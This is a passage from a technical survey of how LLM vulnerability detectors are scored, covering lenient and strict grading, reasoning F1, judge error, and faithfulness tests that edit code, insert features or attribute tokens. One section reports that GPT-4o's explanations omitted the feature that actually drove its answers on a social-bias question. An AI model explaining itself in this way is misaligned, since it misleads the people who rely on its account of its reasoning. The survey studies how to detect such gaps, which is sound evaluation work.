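The lenient treatment of patched code comes from CORRECT, an earlier framework introduced in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In CORRECT, an alarm on a patched function is a false positive only if it reports the flaw that the patch fixed. An alarm about anything else counts as a true negative.

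The argument for leniency is that a benchmark shows only that one flaw is gone from a patched function. The function may have others, or the model may lack the code needed to rule them out. In an example from Li, Xu and colleagues, a patched function requests memory through a custom function, `erealloc`. GPT-4o was given only the patched function and warned that `erealloc` might fail and return a null pointer. In fact `erealloc` ends the program when it fails, but a human reviewer without its source code could have raised the same concern.

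Human graders can also wrongly dismiss an alarm. *To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes a patched function that calculates how much memory to request by multiplying together two numbers, each at most 32,767, and the size of a pointer. GPT-4 warned that the result could still overflow a 32-bit number, so the program would request too little memory. The researchers classed this warning as an arithmetic error because they calculated that the largest possible result fits. With 8-byte pointers, however, the largest result is 8,589,410,312, about twice the 32-bit maximum. The figure they give is what is left after that number wraps around. If the allocation function takes a 32-bit size, as their calculation assumes, GPT-4's warning was right.

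But the lenient rule excuses an alarm without anyone checking whether it is true. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, show how much this can matter. In their system, one LLM agent looks for exploitable statements in a C or C++ function, and another agent confirms or rejects each of them. They ran it on 200 vulnerable–patched pairs and scored the same output in three ways:

- *Verdict only* ignores the explanations.
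- *Strict* requires the right cause at the right line, and counts every alarm on patched code as false.
- *Lenient* follows CORRECT, so the line does not matter and an alarm on patched code counts only if it reports the repaired flaw.

| Model | Patched functions flagged | F1, verdict only | F1, strict | F1, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (highest effort tested) | 54% | 0.756 | 0.643 | 0.868 |
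| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61% | 0.684 | 0.521 | 0.746 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 0.598 | 0.478 | 0.616 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 23% | 0.505 | 0.349 | 0.428 |

For three of the four models, the lenient score is higher than the score that ignores explanations. Opus 5.5 flagged 108 of the 200 patched functions, and its published lenient scores are possible only if 18 or 19 of these still counted as false positives. The lenient rule therefore counted about 90 alarms as correct "not vulnerable" verdicts, even though a developer would have had to read each alarm.

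Li, Xu and colleagues also use a stricter mode. When a model flags a patched function for an unrelated reason, they tell it to ignore that concern and look again, up to four times. This shows whether the model eventually reports the repaired flaw, but not whether the unrelated concern was real.

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) also uses the lenient rule and describes the resulting precision as an upper bound. Counting every alarm on patched code as false gives a lower bound, since some of those alarms may report real flaws. In the worked example, reasoning F1 is 0.526 if all 40 alarms count as false and 0.667 if none do. Publishing both figures is more informative than choosing one, because the gap shows how much the score depends on unchecked alarms.

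### What Lu and colleagues found with ten models

GPT-5 drafted the references in Lu and colleagues' study by summarizing the available evidence on each flaw into a diagnosis of the root cause. It marked a case unresolved if the evidence conflicted or was insufficient. Researchers reviewed the 94 unresolved cases, settled 14 and discarded 80. Two of them also worked out the causes of 100 randomly chosen resolved cases from the evidence, without seeing GPT-5's answers, and reached the same diagnosis every time.

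The test set has 228 samples, a vulnerable and a patched version of the code for each of those 114 CVEs. Ten models examined every sample with two prompts. The basic prompt gave the code and its context, and the CWE-guided prompt also named a weakness type and asked whether it was present. GPT-5, which had also drafted the references, graded all 4,560 replies against them. It was not one of the ten models tested.

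The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts, and GPT-5 found wrong reasoning behind 725 of them (30.3%). The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the CWE-guided one. Naming the weakness helped much more with some types than others. For null pointer errors, the share of all replies with wrong reasoning fell from 72.5% to 52.0%, but for out-of-bounds writes it fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%.

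Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have produced about 2,280 correct verdicts. The models produced only 2,394, so many of their correct verdicts were probably luck, and a lucky verdict is unlikely to come with the right cause. The 30.3% rate could be quite different for models that are good at the task.

The 30.3% figure also covers correct verdicts on both vulnerable and patched code. Some of the 725 were "not vulnerable" verdicts with poor reasons, which still count as true negatives in the adjusted matrix, so a reader can't calculate reasoning F1 from that percentage.

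Reasoning F1 was much lower than ordinary F1 for every model. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had ordinary F1 scores of about 60–65% and reasoning F1 scores between about 29% and 50%, depending on the prompt. Even their ordinary scores were below the 67% that a program would get by always printing "vulnerable". Llama 3.1 8B behaved almost like that program. With the basic prompt, its recall was above 80% but its reasoning recall was below 10%, so it gave the right cause for fewer than one in eight of the vulnerable samples it flagged.

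The lenient rule had little effect in this study. GPT-5 marked 1,714 explanations as matches, and 1,669 of them accompanied correct verdicts. The other 45 accompanied wrong verdicts, so the rule could have turned at most 45 of the 2,166 wrong verdicts from alarms on patched code into true negatives.

### How judge errors affect the 30.3%

Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's grades against those of human experts on 200 explanations it had marked as matches and 200 it had marked as mismatches. They report error rates of 1.5% on matches and 9% on mismatches. Even these rates change the result slightly, and earlier examples showed that judges can err much more often.

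Correcting the 30.3% takes two assumptions. One is that the error rates are conditional on the judge's label, so that 9% of the explanations GPT-5 marked as mismatches were really matches. The other is that the rates, which come from a sample of all replies, also hold for replies with correct verdicts. Then:

- 725 × 0.09 ≈ 65 explanations that GPT-5 wrongly rejected
- 1,669 × 0.015 ≈ 25 explanations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted
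- 725 − 65 + 25 = 685 explanations with wrong reasoning
- 685 / 2,394 = 28.6%

If the rates are instead conditional on the experts' label, GPT-5 rejected 91% of the wrong explanations and 1.5% of the right ones. The correction formula for judge errors then gives (0.303 − 0.015) / (0.91 − 0.015), or 32.2%. The sampling method supports the lower figure, because the researchers drew equal numbers of explanations that GPT-5 had labelled right and wrong. The assumption that the same rates apply to explanations accompanying correct verdicts is harder to defend, because those explanations may be closer to the true cause than typical ones and so harder to grade.

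Checking whether a model names the right CWE type is a poor substitute for having an LLM judge its explanation. Li, Yu and Wang examined 400 replies about vulnerable code from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The verdict was right in 138 replies, and 16 of these also named a CWE type close enough to the true one. Nine of those 16 gave an unrelated root cause, while about eight of the other 122 gave the right root cause under the wrong type. About 15 replies were therefore right on each measure, but only seven were right on both.

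### Newer models

All ten models in Lu and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-3.5 going back to 2022. Models have since become much better at this work. *SoK* (2026), a review of LLMs in vulnerability research, concludes that LLM agents can now find and validate vulnerabilities at an expert level without human help. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues gave the task to two coding agents that could retrieve extra code. Reasoning F1 was 78.5% for Claude Code and 81.4% for OpenAI's Codex.

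The gap between verdicts and explanations still exists, though. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) tested three models on 100 vulnerable–patched pairs of Python functions, with a second, smaller model to search the rest of the project for relevant code. They counted every alarm on patched code as false. They did not report reasoning F1, but their other results are enough to calculate it.

| Model | Hits | Hits with the right cause | False alarms | F1 | Reasoning F1 |
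|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 36 | 45 | 0.711 | 0.398 |
| GLM-4.7 | 59 | 32 | 38 | 0.599 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 36 | 28 | 0.586 | 0.439 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the best F1 by a wide margin and GPT-5.2 has the worst, but GPT-5.2 ranks first once explanations count. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the wrong cause for 55% of its hits. GPT-5.2 correctly explained as many flaws, with 17 fewer false alarms and 27 fewer wrongly explained hits.

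Some of those wrong causes may have been real flaws, because Sun and Meng mark an explanation as wrong if it describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one.

Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Pinzger and colleagues' tests, did better. It flagged 187 of the 200 vulnerable functions and identified the right cause at the right line in 146, so 22% of its hits missed the cause, the line or both. If only the cause has to be right, the figure is about 10%. Most of the CVEs date from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have seen descriptions of them in training.

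Opus 5.5 also had several attempts at each function, because it could confirm more than one statement as exploitable and needed only one correct statement for a hit. It confirmed 450 statements in the vulnerable functions, an average of more than two per function. Across the vulnerable and patched functions, it confirmed 731, of which 230 (31.5%) gave the right line and the right cause. A developer checking all 731 would find that about two in three did not describe the known flaw.

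In real projects, far fewer than half of all functions are vulnerable. Pinzger and colleagues estimate that if the share were 3% and Opus 5.5 flagged safe functions as often as it flagged patched ones, a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find one that was vulnerable, and about 25 to find one that was also correctly explained. At that share, false alarms lower precision far more than wrong explanations do.

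### Getting both versions right

In Lu and colleagues' pair test, a model passes only if its explanation matches the reference on both versions. This is stricter than reasoning F1 because the model must correctly explain why the patched version is safe. Every model passed fewer than 30% of the pairs.

They infer that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the failures include pairs in which the model never identified the flaw. Suppose a model names the right cause in 40 of 100 vulnerable functions and also gets the patched version right in 28 of those 40. It fails on 72% of the pairs, but it gets the patched version right in 70% of the cases where it identified the flaw.

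Steenhoek and colleagues ran an earlier version of this test using only the models' verdicts. On average, their 14 models gave the same verdict to both versions in 69.7% of pairs, got both right in 16.3%, and got both wrong in 14.0%. When the verdicts differed, the models picked the vulnerable version only slightly more often than chance.

By the same measure, Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict on both versions in 42% of Pinzger and colleagues' pairs and the wrong verdict on both in 2.5%. In 36.5% of pairs, it also found the right cause at the right line in the vulnerable version. Liu and Böhme's auditing method, using the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one for 33 of 50 pairs. They instruct the model to infer what the developers assumed and then look for ways to break those assumptions, so better instructions may account for part of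 the improvement since 2024.

### Explaining the same flaw in rewritten code

Lu and colleagues tested whether correct explanations depend on superficial features of the code, using 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small test programs with known flaws. They removed comments and names that revealed the flaw, then rewrote each program with changes such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They did not change the lines that caused the flaw, and two researchers checked that each program still behaved the same.

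The ten models' average reasoning F1 fell from 53.5% to 26.8% with the basic prompt and from 62.0% to 47.5% with the CWE-guided prompt. Lu and colleagues give the falls as 26.7% and 14.5%, but these are percentage points, and the relative falls are about 50% and 23%. The models varied widely. With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.1% to 22.9%, while QwQ-32B fell only from 89.1% to 72.1%. With the CWE-guided prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 51.5% to 57.8%, and its replies showed that it had detected the rewriting.

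Lu and colleagues conclude that any fall in reasoning F1 indicates too much reliance on irrelevant features. That seems too strong, because code that never runs makes a program harder for anyone to follow, and the models may have seen the original Juliet programs in training. The fall can also come from changes in the verdicts, the explanations or both. An evaluator could separate these by comparing *h*, the share of hits with the right cause, before and after the rewriting.

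### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Lu and colleagues read 400 explanations and sorted the errors into 12 types. GPT-5 then used the same types to classify all 2,846 explanations it had marked as mismatches. Most errors came from misreading what the code does or from faulty logic. One of the most common errors was ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check that already prevents the flaw. The claim that `greet` copies an unlimited number of bytes is an example. Invented variables and function calls were less common.

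Steenhoek and colleagues found the same weakness in older models, which misunderstood the check in 80 of the 159 replies that discussed a bounds or null check. Sun and Meng report a different problem in newer models. When these models got the cause wrong, they often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was. They did worst on flaws where something was missing, such as a permission check, and no line of code looked dangerous.

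To reduce such errors, Lu and colleagues trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. Reasoning F1 was on average 13.3% higher than with other methods. With the CWE-guided prompt, one 8-billion-parameter model reached 78.9% on a separate set of 114 samples, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

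## Testing faithfulness by changing the code

A model can score well on Reasoning F1 by naming the right cause, even if something else, such as a call to `memcpy`, produced the verdict. An evaluator can check for this with a *counterfactual edit*, a change to the input that tests whether the verdict changes as the explanation implies. If a missing length check caused the verdict, adding the check should change the verdict, and renaming a variable should not.

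### Predicting the verdict after an edit

Here again is `greet`:

```c
1  void greet(const char *src, size_t len) {
2      char name[32];
3      if (len > sizeof name)
4          return;
5      memcpy(name, src, len);
6      name[len] = '\0';
7      printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
8  }
```

Suppose a classifier labels the code vulnerable and explains that line 3 lets `len` equal the size of the buffer, so line 6 writes past the end. The evaluator makes one edit at a time and submits each version in a new conversation, so the classifier has no access to its earlier answers.

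| Edit | Verdict to expect if the explanation is faithful | What a different verdict could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Change `>` to `>=` on line 3 | Not vulnerable | The length check did not drive the verdict, or the model misread the new check |
| Delete line 6 and make line 7 print exactly `len` characters | Not vulnerable | The write on line 6 did not drive the verdict, or the model has another concern |
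| Rename `name` to `city` | Vulnerable | The variable's name affected the verdict, and the explanation left this out |
| Replace `memcpy` with a loop that copies the same bytes | Vulnerable | The call to `memcpy` drove the verdict |
| Change `name[32]` to `name[64]` | Vulnerable, because the limit on line 3 grows too | The model reacted to the buffer's size without comparing it with the check |
| Add a comment as long as a typical fix | Vulnerable | The model reacted to comments or to the function's length |

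One unexpected verdict rarely shows whether the original explanation was faithful. If the classifier still answers "vulnerable" after the change to `>=`, the evaluator should read the new explanation. If that explanation repeats the claim about line 3, the model has probably misread the operator. If it raises a different flaw, the model may have had two reasons from the start, each enough for the verdict, so removing one didn't change the answer.

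Testing several edits is more informative than testing one. If a classifier labels the code "vulnerable" after both repairs but "not vulnerable" when a loop replaces `memcpy`, it is relying on `memcpy`, regardless of its explanation.

### Faithful explanations of mistaken verdicts

Grading an explanation against the known cause tests whether it is right about the code. An edit tests whether it is right about the model. The mistaken claim that nothing limits the copy on line 5, from a classifier that overlooks line 3, leads to different expectations:

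| Edit | True state of the edited code | Verdict to expect from the correct explanation | Verdict to expect from the mistaken one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `>` to `>=` on line 3 | Safe | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Limit the copy on line 5 to 32 bytes | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

If this classifier returns the verdicts in the last column, it is wrong about both versions, but its explanation is faithful.

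A model that flags a patched function may have misunderstood the fix, so its explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. Such misunderstandings could also account for many of the failures that Lu and colleagues found on vulnerable–patched pairs and disguised code. To test faithfulness, the evaluator has to work out the expected verdict from the explanation, not from the correct label. The test therefore also works on new code whose correct label nobody knows.

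Edits can also help find incorrect explanations. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain how to fix altered versions of a buggy program. They then ask the same model whether each explanation applies to the original program, which it should if and only if both versions have the same bug. When the model contradicts itself, they flag its original explanation as incorrect. On average, 92% of flagged explanations were incorrect, and the method caught 64% of the incorrect ones. They acknowledge that it can miss a model that makes the same mistake consistently, as a faithful but mistaken classifier might.

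### Inserting a feature and looking for it in the explanation

An early test of this kind for written explanations comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. It has four steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the input.
3. If the answer changes, read the explanation for the new answer.
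4. Count that explanation as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

In one example, a model had to decide how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the model's answer from neutral to contradiction. The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

The score is the share of all test inputs for which the evaluator finds such a case:

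unfaithfulness = share of answers that changed × share of those whose explanation omits the insertion

For one small model on commonsense questions, insertions changed 67.5% of the answers, and 87.5% of the new explanations didn't mention the insertion. Multiplying these gives a score of 59%, the highest in the study. The highest scores on the other two datasets were 52% and 37%.

These percentages depend on how hard the evaluator searches. Atanasova and colleagues tried four words at each of four positions, and they note that more attempts could reveal more unfaithful explanations. Results from two studies are therefore comparable only if the evaluators searched equally hard. An explanation also passes the test if it mentions the inserted word at all, however irrelevant the mention, and it can wrongly fail if the insertion only drew the model's attention to another part of the input.

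*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, but has an LLM write 20 insertions for each input, which avoids some of the odd phrases that random words produce. CC-SHAP, from *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), instead compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

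In code, the insertion could be a comment, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. An evaluator might add `/* callers guarantee len < 32 */` above line 5 of `greet`. If the verdict changes to "not vulnerable", the explanation should mention the comment. The new verdict might be reasonable, since the function would be safe if the comment were true, but the test only checks whether the explanation includes what changed the verdict.

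*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes a related experiment on vulnerable and patched versions of C and C++ functions. An LLM audits each function alongside notes from a static analyser, a program that checks code without running it. The researchers vary whether the notes are relevant and true while keeping the code, model and task fixed, so they can attribute differences in the verdicts to the notes. An evaluator could turn this into a faithfulness test by checking whether the explanation cites the note that changed the verdict.

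### Comparing what moves the answer with what the explanation cites

An insertion test checks for one hidden influence at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compares all the main concepts in a question. A second LLM lists the concepts, such as a person's age or job, and writes new versions of the question, each with one concept changed or removed. The researchers then collect 50 answers to each version and calculate three quantities.

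The *causal effect* (CE) of a concept measures how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes:

CE = average of D(P‖Q) over the altered versions, where D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here Q(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P(y) is its probability after the edit. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

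Suppose a classifier flags `greet` in 90% of runs, in 20% after the fix, and in 80% after a variable is renamed. The effect of the fix is 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) = 1.36, and the effect of renaming is 0.04. The classifier still usually answers "vulnerable" after the renaming, so a test that only checks whether the verdict changed would probably miss that small effect.

The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and altered versions. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts. It is close to 1 if explanations mostly cite the concepts with a high CE, and negative if they mostly cite those with a low CE.

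One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The right answer is that nobody can tell.

| Concept | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| The event they were helping with | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
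| Faithfulness | −0.34 | | 0.72 | |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which affected its answers most. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers. The model usually answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group, and that its explanations did not reveal this.

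GPT-3.5 scored much higher even though its explanations also omitted wealth, so a model can score well while its explanations leave out something important. The table of effects is more useful than the score because it shows what the explanations omit.

Scores for single questions are also uncertain, because a correlation across three concepts uses only three data points. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise by fitting one statistical model to all the questions, so each question's score also depends on the others. For this question, all three effects for Claude 3.5 Sonnet round to 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate, yet the model's score is 0.45.

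Across 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Across 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so these figures are weak evidence that GPT-3.5, the older model, was more faithful.

To use the method on `greet`, an evaluator could treat four things as concepts: the comparison on line 3, the write on line 6, the choice of copying function and the variable names. Matton and colleagues warn that correlated concepts can cause problems, and many concepts in code are correlated. For example, an evaluator can't remove the buffer without also removing the check on its size.

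### Whether an explanation helps to predict other verdicts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, with a score called *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG). Applied to a security classifier, the procedure would be:

1. The classifier labels a function and explains its verdict.
2. The evaluator prepares related functions, such as edited versions.
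3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original function, its verdict and a related function. It predicts the classifier's verdict on the related function, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The classifier labels the related functions, and the evaluator scores the predictions.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

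Suppose the predictor is right about 140 of 200 edited functions without explanations and 158 with them. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, which means the explanations removed 30% of its errors. An NSG of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

The choice of edits affects the score. If most edits only rename variables, the verdict will rarely change, and a predictor that always repeats the original verdict may be right 95% of the time. Explanations could then help only with the few cases that predictor gets wrong, so chance would have a large effect on NSG. A useful test set needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not.

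The paper reports results for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of related inputs, with five predictors. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. It also varied by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes records and 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

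Some failures come from randomness in the model's answers, which no explanation could help predict. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor of the model's most likely answers would have reached an NSG of 78%, but the measured NSG was 36%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

An explanation might also help simply because it is sensible. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The replacements achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower than the models' own explanations. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore required no special knowledge of the model that gave the answer.

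Evaluators of security classifiers should make the same comparison, because a correct explanation from any source could help a predictor work out which edited functions are vulnerable. If the classifier is accurate, that alone would improve predictions of its verdicts, so a high NSG could reflect the explanations' correctness more than their faithfulness.

### Which tests researchers have run on security data

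The insertion test, concept comparison and NSG all come from outside security, so applying them to vulnerability explanations is still a proposal.

| Test | Where researchers ran it | Compares edits with explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion test | Sentence pairs and commonsense questions | Yes |
| Concept comparison | Social-bias and medical questions | Yes |
| NSG | Health, business and ethics data | Yes |
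| Keeping or removing cited evidence | Industrial network traffic | Yes |
| Renaming, unused code, comments and fixes | Source code | Usually scores only the verdict |

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different faithfulness measures can give substantially different results for the same explanations. Evaluators should therefore report which test produced a score rather than just calling it "faithfulness".

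The closest security example is a study of attacks on industrial equipment. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, asked GPT-4o to label network messages as normal or critical. They reduced each message to a few tokens, such as its direction, function code and timing. In a second request, the model copied out the tokens that supported its verdict and proposed one change that should reverse it. The researchers then edited the messages:

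- When they kept only the cited tokens, the verdict passed their test of staying the same without losing confidence in 95.6% of cases.
- When they removed the cited tokens, the verdict changed in 73.2% of cases.
- When they applied the model's proposed change, the verdict changed in 23.4% of cases.

The classifier had an F1 of 0.98 on critical messages in both datasets, yet fewer than a quarter of its proposed changes reversed its verdict. Some messages may have had no single change that would reverse it, so this does not mean that three-quarters of its explanations were unfaithful.

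The results for removing evidence are also less convincing than they look. Removal changed 95.3% of critical verdicts but only 44.2% of normal ones, so the model mostly answered "normal" when part of the message was missing. Removing other tokens might have had a similar effect, but Kong and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Security classifiers often suggest a patch, which makes it easy to test a change that the model itself proposes. The evaluator applies the patch and asks for a new verdict. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this kind of test on film reviews and sentence pairs. Their score is the share of a model's edits that change its own answer:

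flip rate = edits that change the answer / all edits

Each doubling of model size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its edits more plausible but less faithful. They were smaller and closer to what people had marked as evidence, but the flip rate fell.

Studies of source code mostly check whether verdicts stay the same after harmless edits. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), for example, renames functions and parameters, and adds comments and code that can never run. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports that such edits lowered its classifier's precision and raised its recall on PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. When precision and recall move in opposite directions, F1 can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change. *SoK* reports little correlation between accuracy on the original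 code and stability under edits, so a good F1 does not show that a classifier's verdicts would stay the same even after renaming.

### Problems with editing the input

The main objection to edit tests is that the edited input may look unnatural. A model might change its verdict because a variable has a random string for a name, and an evaluator would learn little from that about ordinary code. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, therefore chooses new names that suit the context and that a developer might use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids editing inputs in its main tests by pairing real records that differ in at most two features. For code, an evaluator could pair a function with a real fix or an earlier version of it.

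Real fixes have side effects too, such as making the function longer. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that 81% of the fixes in PrimeVul's training data did this. They tested CodeBERT, a small model trained to give each function a probability of being vulnerable, without an explanation. It gave the vulnerable version a higher probability than the fixed version in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This fell to 26% when the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%.

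To separate length from content, they took 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer and added comments to each vulnerable version until the lengths matched. The share of pairs that CodeBERT ranked correctly rose from 12% to 83% with ordinary comments from other functions, 51% with comments written by an LLM, and 28% with comments made only of hyphens. Length clearly affected the scores, but so did the kind of padding, so an evaluator should try several kinds. Larger models may react differently.

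This problem did not show up in ordinary scores because vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer than safe ones. Bian and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a random vulnerable function ranks above a random safe one, and found that a rule using only length scored 0.81, against 0.84 for CodeBERT. With their own method, the model relied less on length and ranked 59% of pairs correctly, but its F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.193. Relying less on an irrelevant clue can therefore lower a classifier's F1.

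Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the edited part and answer from what it learned in training. A model that recognises `get_conn_text` from memcached might report the known flaw even after an evaluator fixes it. They accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the explanation attributes the verdict to code that did not affect it. An evaluator can test whether memory is the cause by repeating the test on newly written functions.

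The model may also never receive the edit. CodeBERT reads only about the first 510 tokens of a function. In PrimeVul's vulnerable functions over 4,000 tokens, 79% of fixes fall entirely after that point. LLMs accept much longer inputs, but a tool that splits or shortens files could cause the same problem.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a missing comma or chance can change a verdict. Evaluators can account for both by running each version several times and including a harmless edit for comparison. Suppose a classifier flags the original function in 18 of 20 runs, the fixed version in 5, and a version with a harmless comment of the same length in 16. The fix removed 13 flags and the comment removed 2, so most of the change probably came from the fix.

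Editing code can also add or remove other flaws. If an evaluator deletes only line 6 of `greet`, the bad write disappears, but `name` no longer ends in a zero byte. The `printf` call may then read past the end of the buffer, so "vulnerable" is still the right verdict. The edit in the first table therefore also changes line 7.

Compiling each version catches broken code, and running it can catch changes in behaviour. Nguyen Tung and colleagues do both. If an edit should preserve the bug, they keep it only if the program still fails the same tests. If an edit should change the bug, they keep it only if the program fails different tests. Five of the 100 programs that Lu and colleagues disguised failed compilation or review and needed revision.

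Compiling the code and running ordinary tests would not reveal every security flaw. For `greet`, the evaluator should also run each version on a 32-byte name, using a tool that detects out-of-bounds writes. This would show whether the known flaw is present, but someone would still have to read the edited code to look for new ones.

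## Testing faithfulness with token attributions and edited reasoning

Tests that edit the code depend on someone choosing good edits. CC-SHAP instead uses the original code and estimates how much each token (a word or piece of a word) influenced the verdict and the explanation. If a model reasons before giving a verdict, evaluators can also alter the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes to match.

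### Shapley values

CC-SHAP relies on *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the input tokens, and the winnings are the probability that the model gives to an output. To find one token's share, an evaluator hides it along with some of the others, records the probability, then reveals the token and records the probability again. The change depends on which other tokens are visible, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the tokens could be revealed:

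φ(j) = average of [P(output with token j visible) − P(output with token j hidden)]

Take two parts of `greet`: the comparison on line 3 and the call to `memcpy`. Suppose the rest of the function is always visible and a classifier gives these probabilities:

| Visible part | Probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Only `memcpy` | 0.6 |
| Only the comparison | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

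Revealing `memcpy` adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Revealing the comparison adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. This classifier relies mostly on `memcpy`, even if its explanation cites lengths.

Shapley values always add up to the total change. A token that never affects the output gets zero, and one that makes the output less likely gets a negative value.

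### From Shapley values to CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find each input token's Shapley value for the verdict.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values. Each token now has a share of the total influence, between −1 and 1.
3. Repeat this for every token of the explanation, then average the shares, so that each input token has one share for the whole explanation.
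4. Compare the two lists of shares using cosine similarity.

Without the division, the two lists would be hard to compare, because the model may give a one-word verdict and a hundred-word explanation very different probabilities. If *v* is the list for the verdict and *e* the list for the explanation, then:

CC-SHAP = Σ v(j) × e(j) / (√Σ v(j)² × √Σ e(j)²)

Suppose an input has three tokens, with shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the verdict and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the explanation. The verdict depended mostly on the first token and the explanation mostly on the last. The numerator is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21 and the denominator is √0.46 × √0.46 = 0.46, so the score is 0.21 / 0.46, or about 0.46. A score of 1 means the shares are in the same proportions, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

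### Consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model could score high if it used the same tokens for its verdict and its explanation, even if it processed them in unrelated ways. Parcalabescu and Frank make the same criticism of tests that edit the input. Wang and colleagues also describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, but they list it under faithfulness metrics.

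The CC-SHAP score also doesn't reflect what the explanation means. "Line 3 allows a length of 32" and "Line 3 blocks a length of 32" might depend on the same tokens and get similar scores, although only one supports a "vulnerable" verdict.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that similar token contributions to the verdict and the explanation are at least necessary for faithfulness. This is doubtful for code. To explain that line 6 writes past the end of `name`, a model has to copy `name` from the function, so that token contributes heavily to the explanation even though it may have had no effect on the verdict. An explanation that correctly describes what drove the verdict could therefore get a low score.

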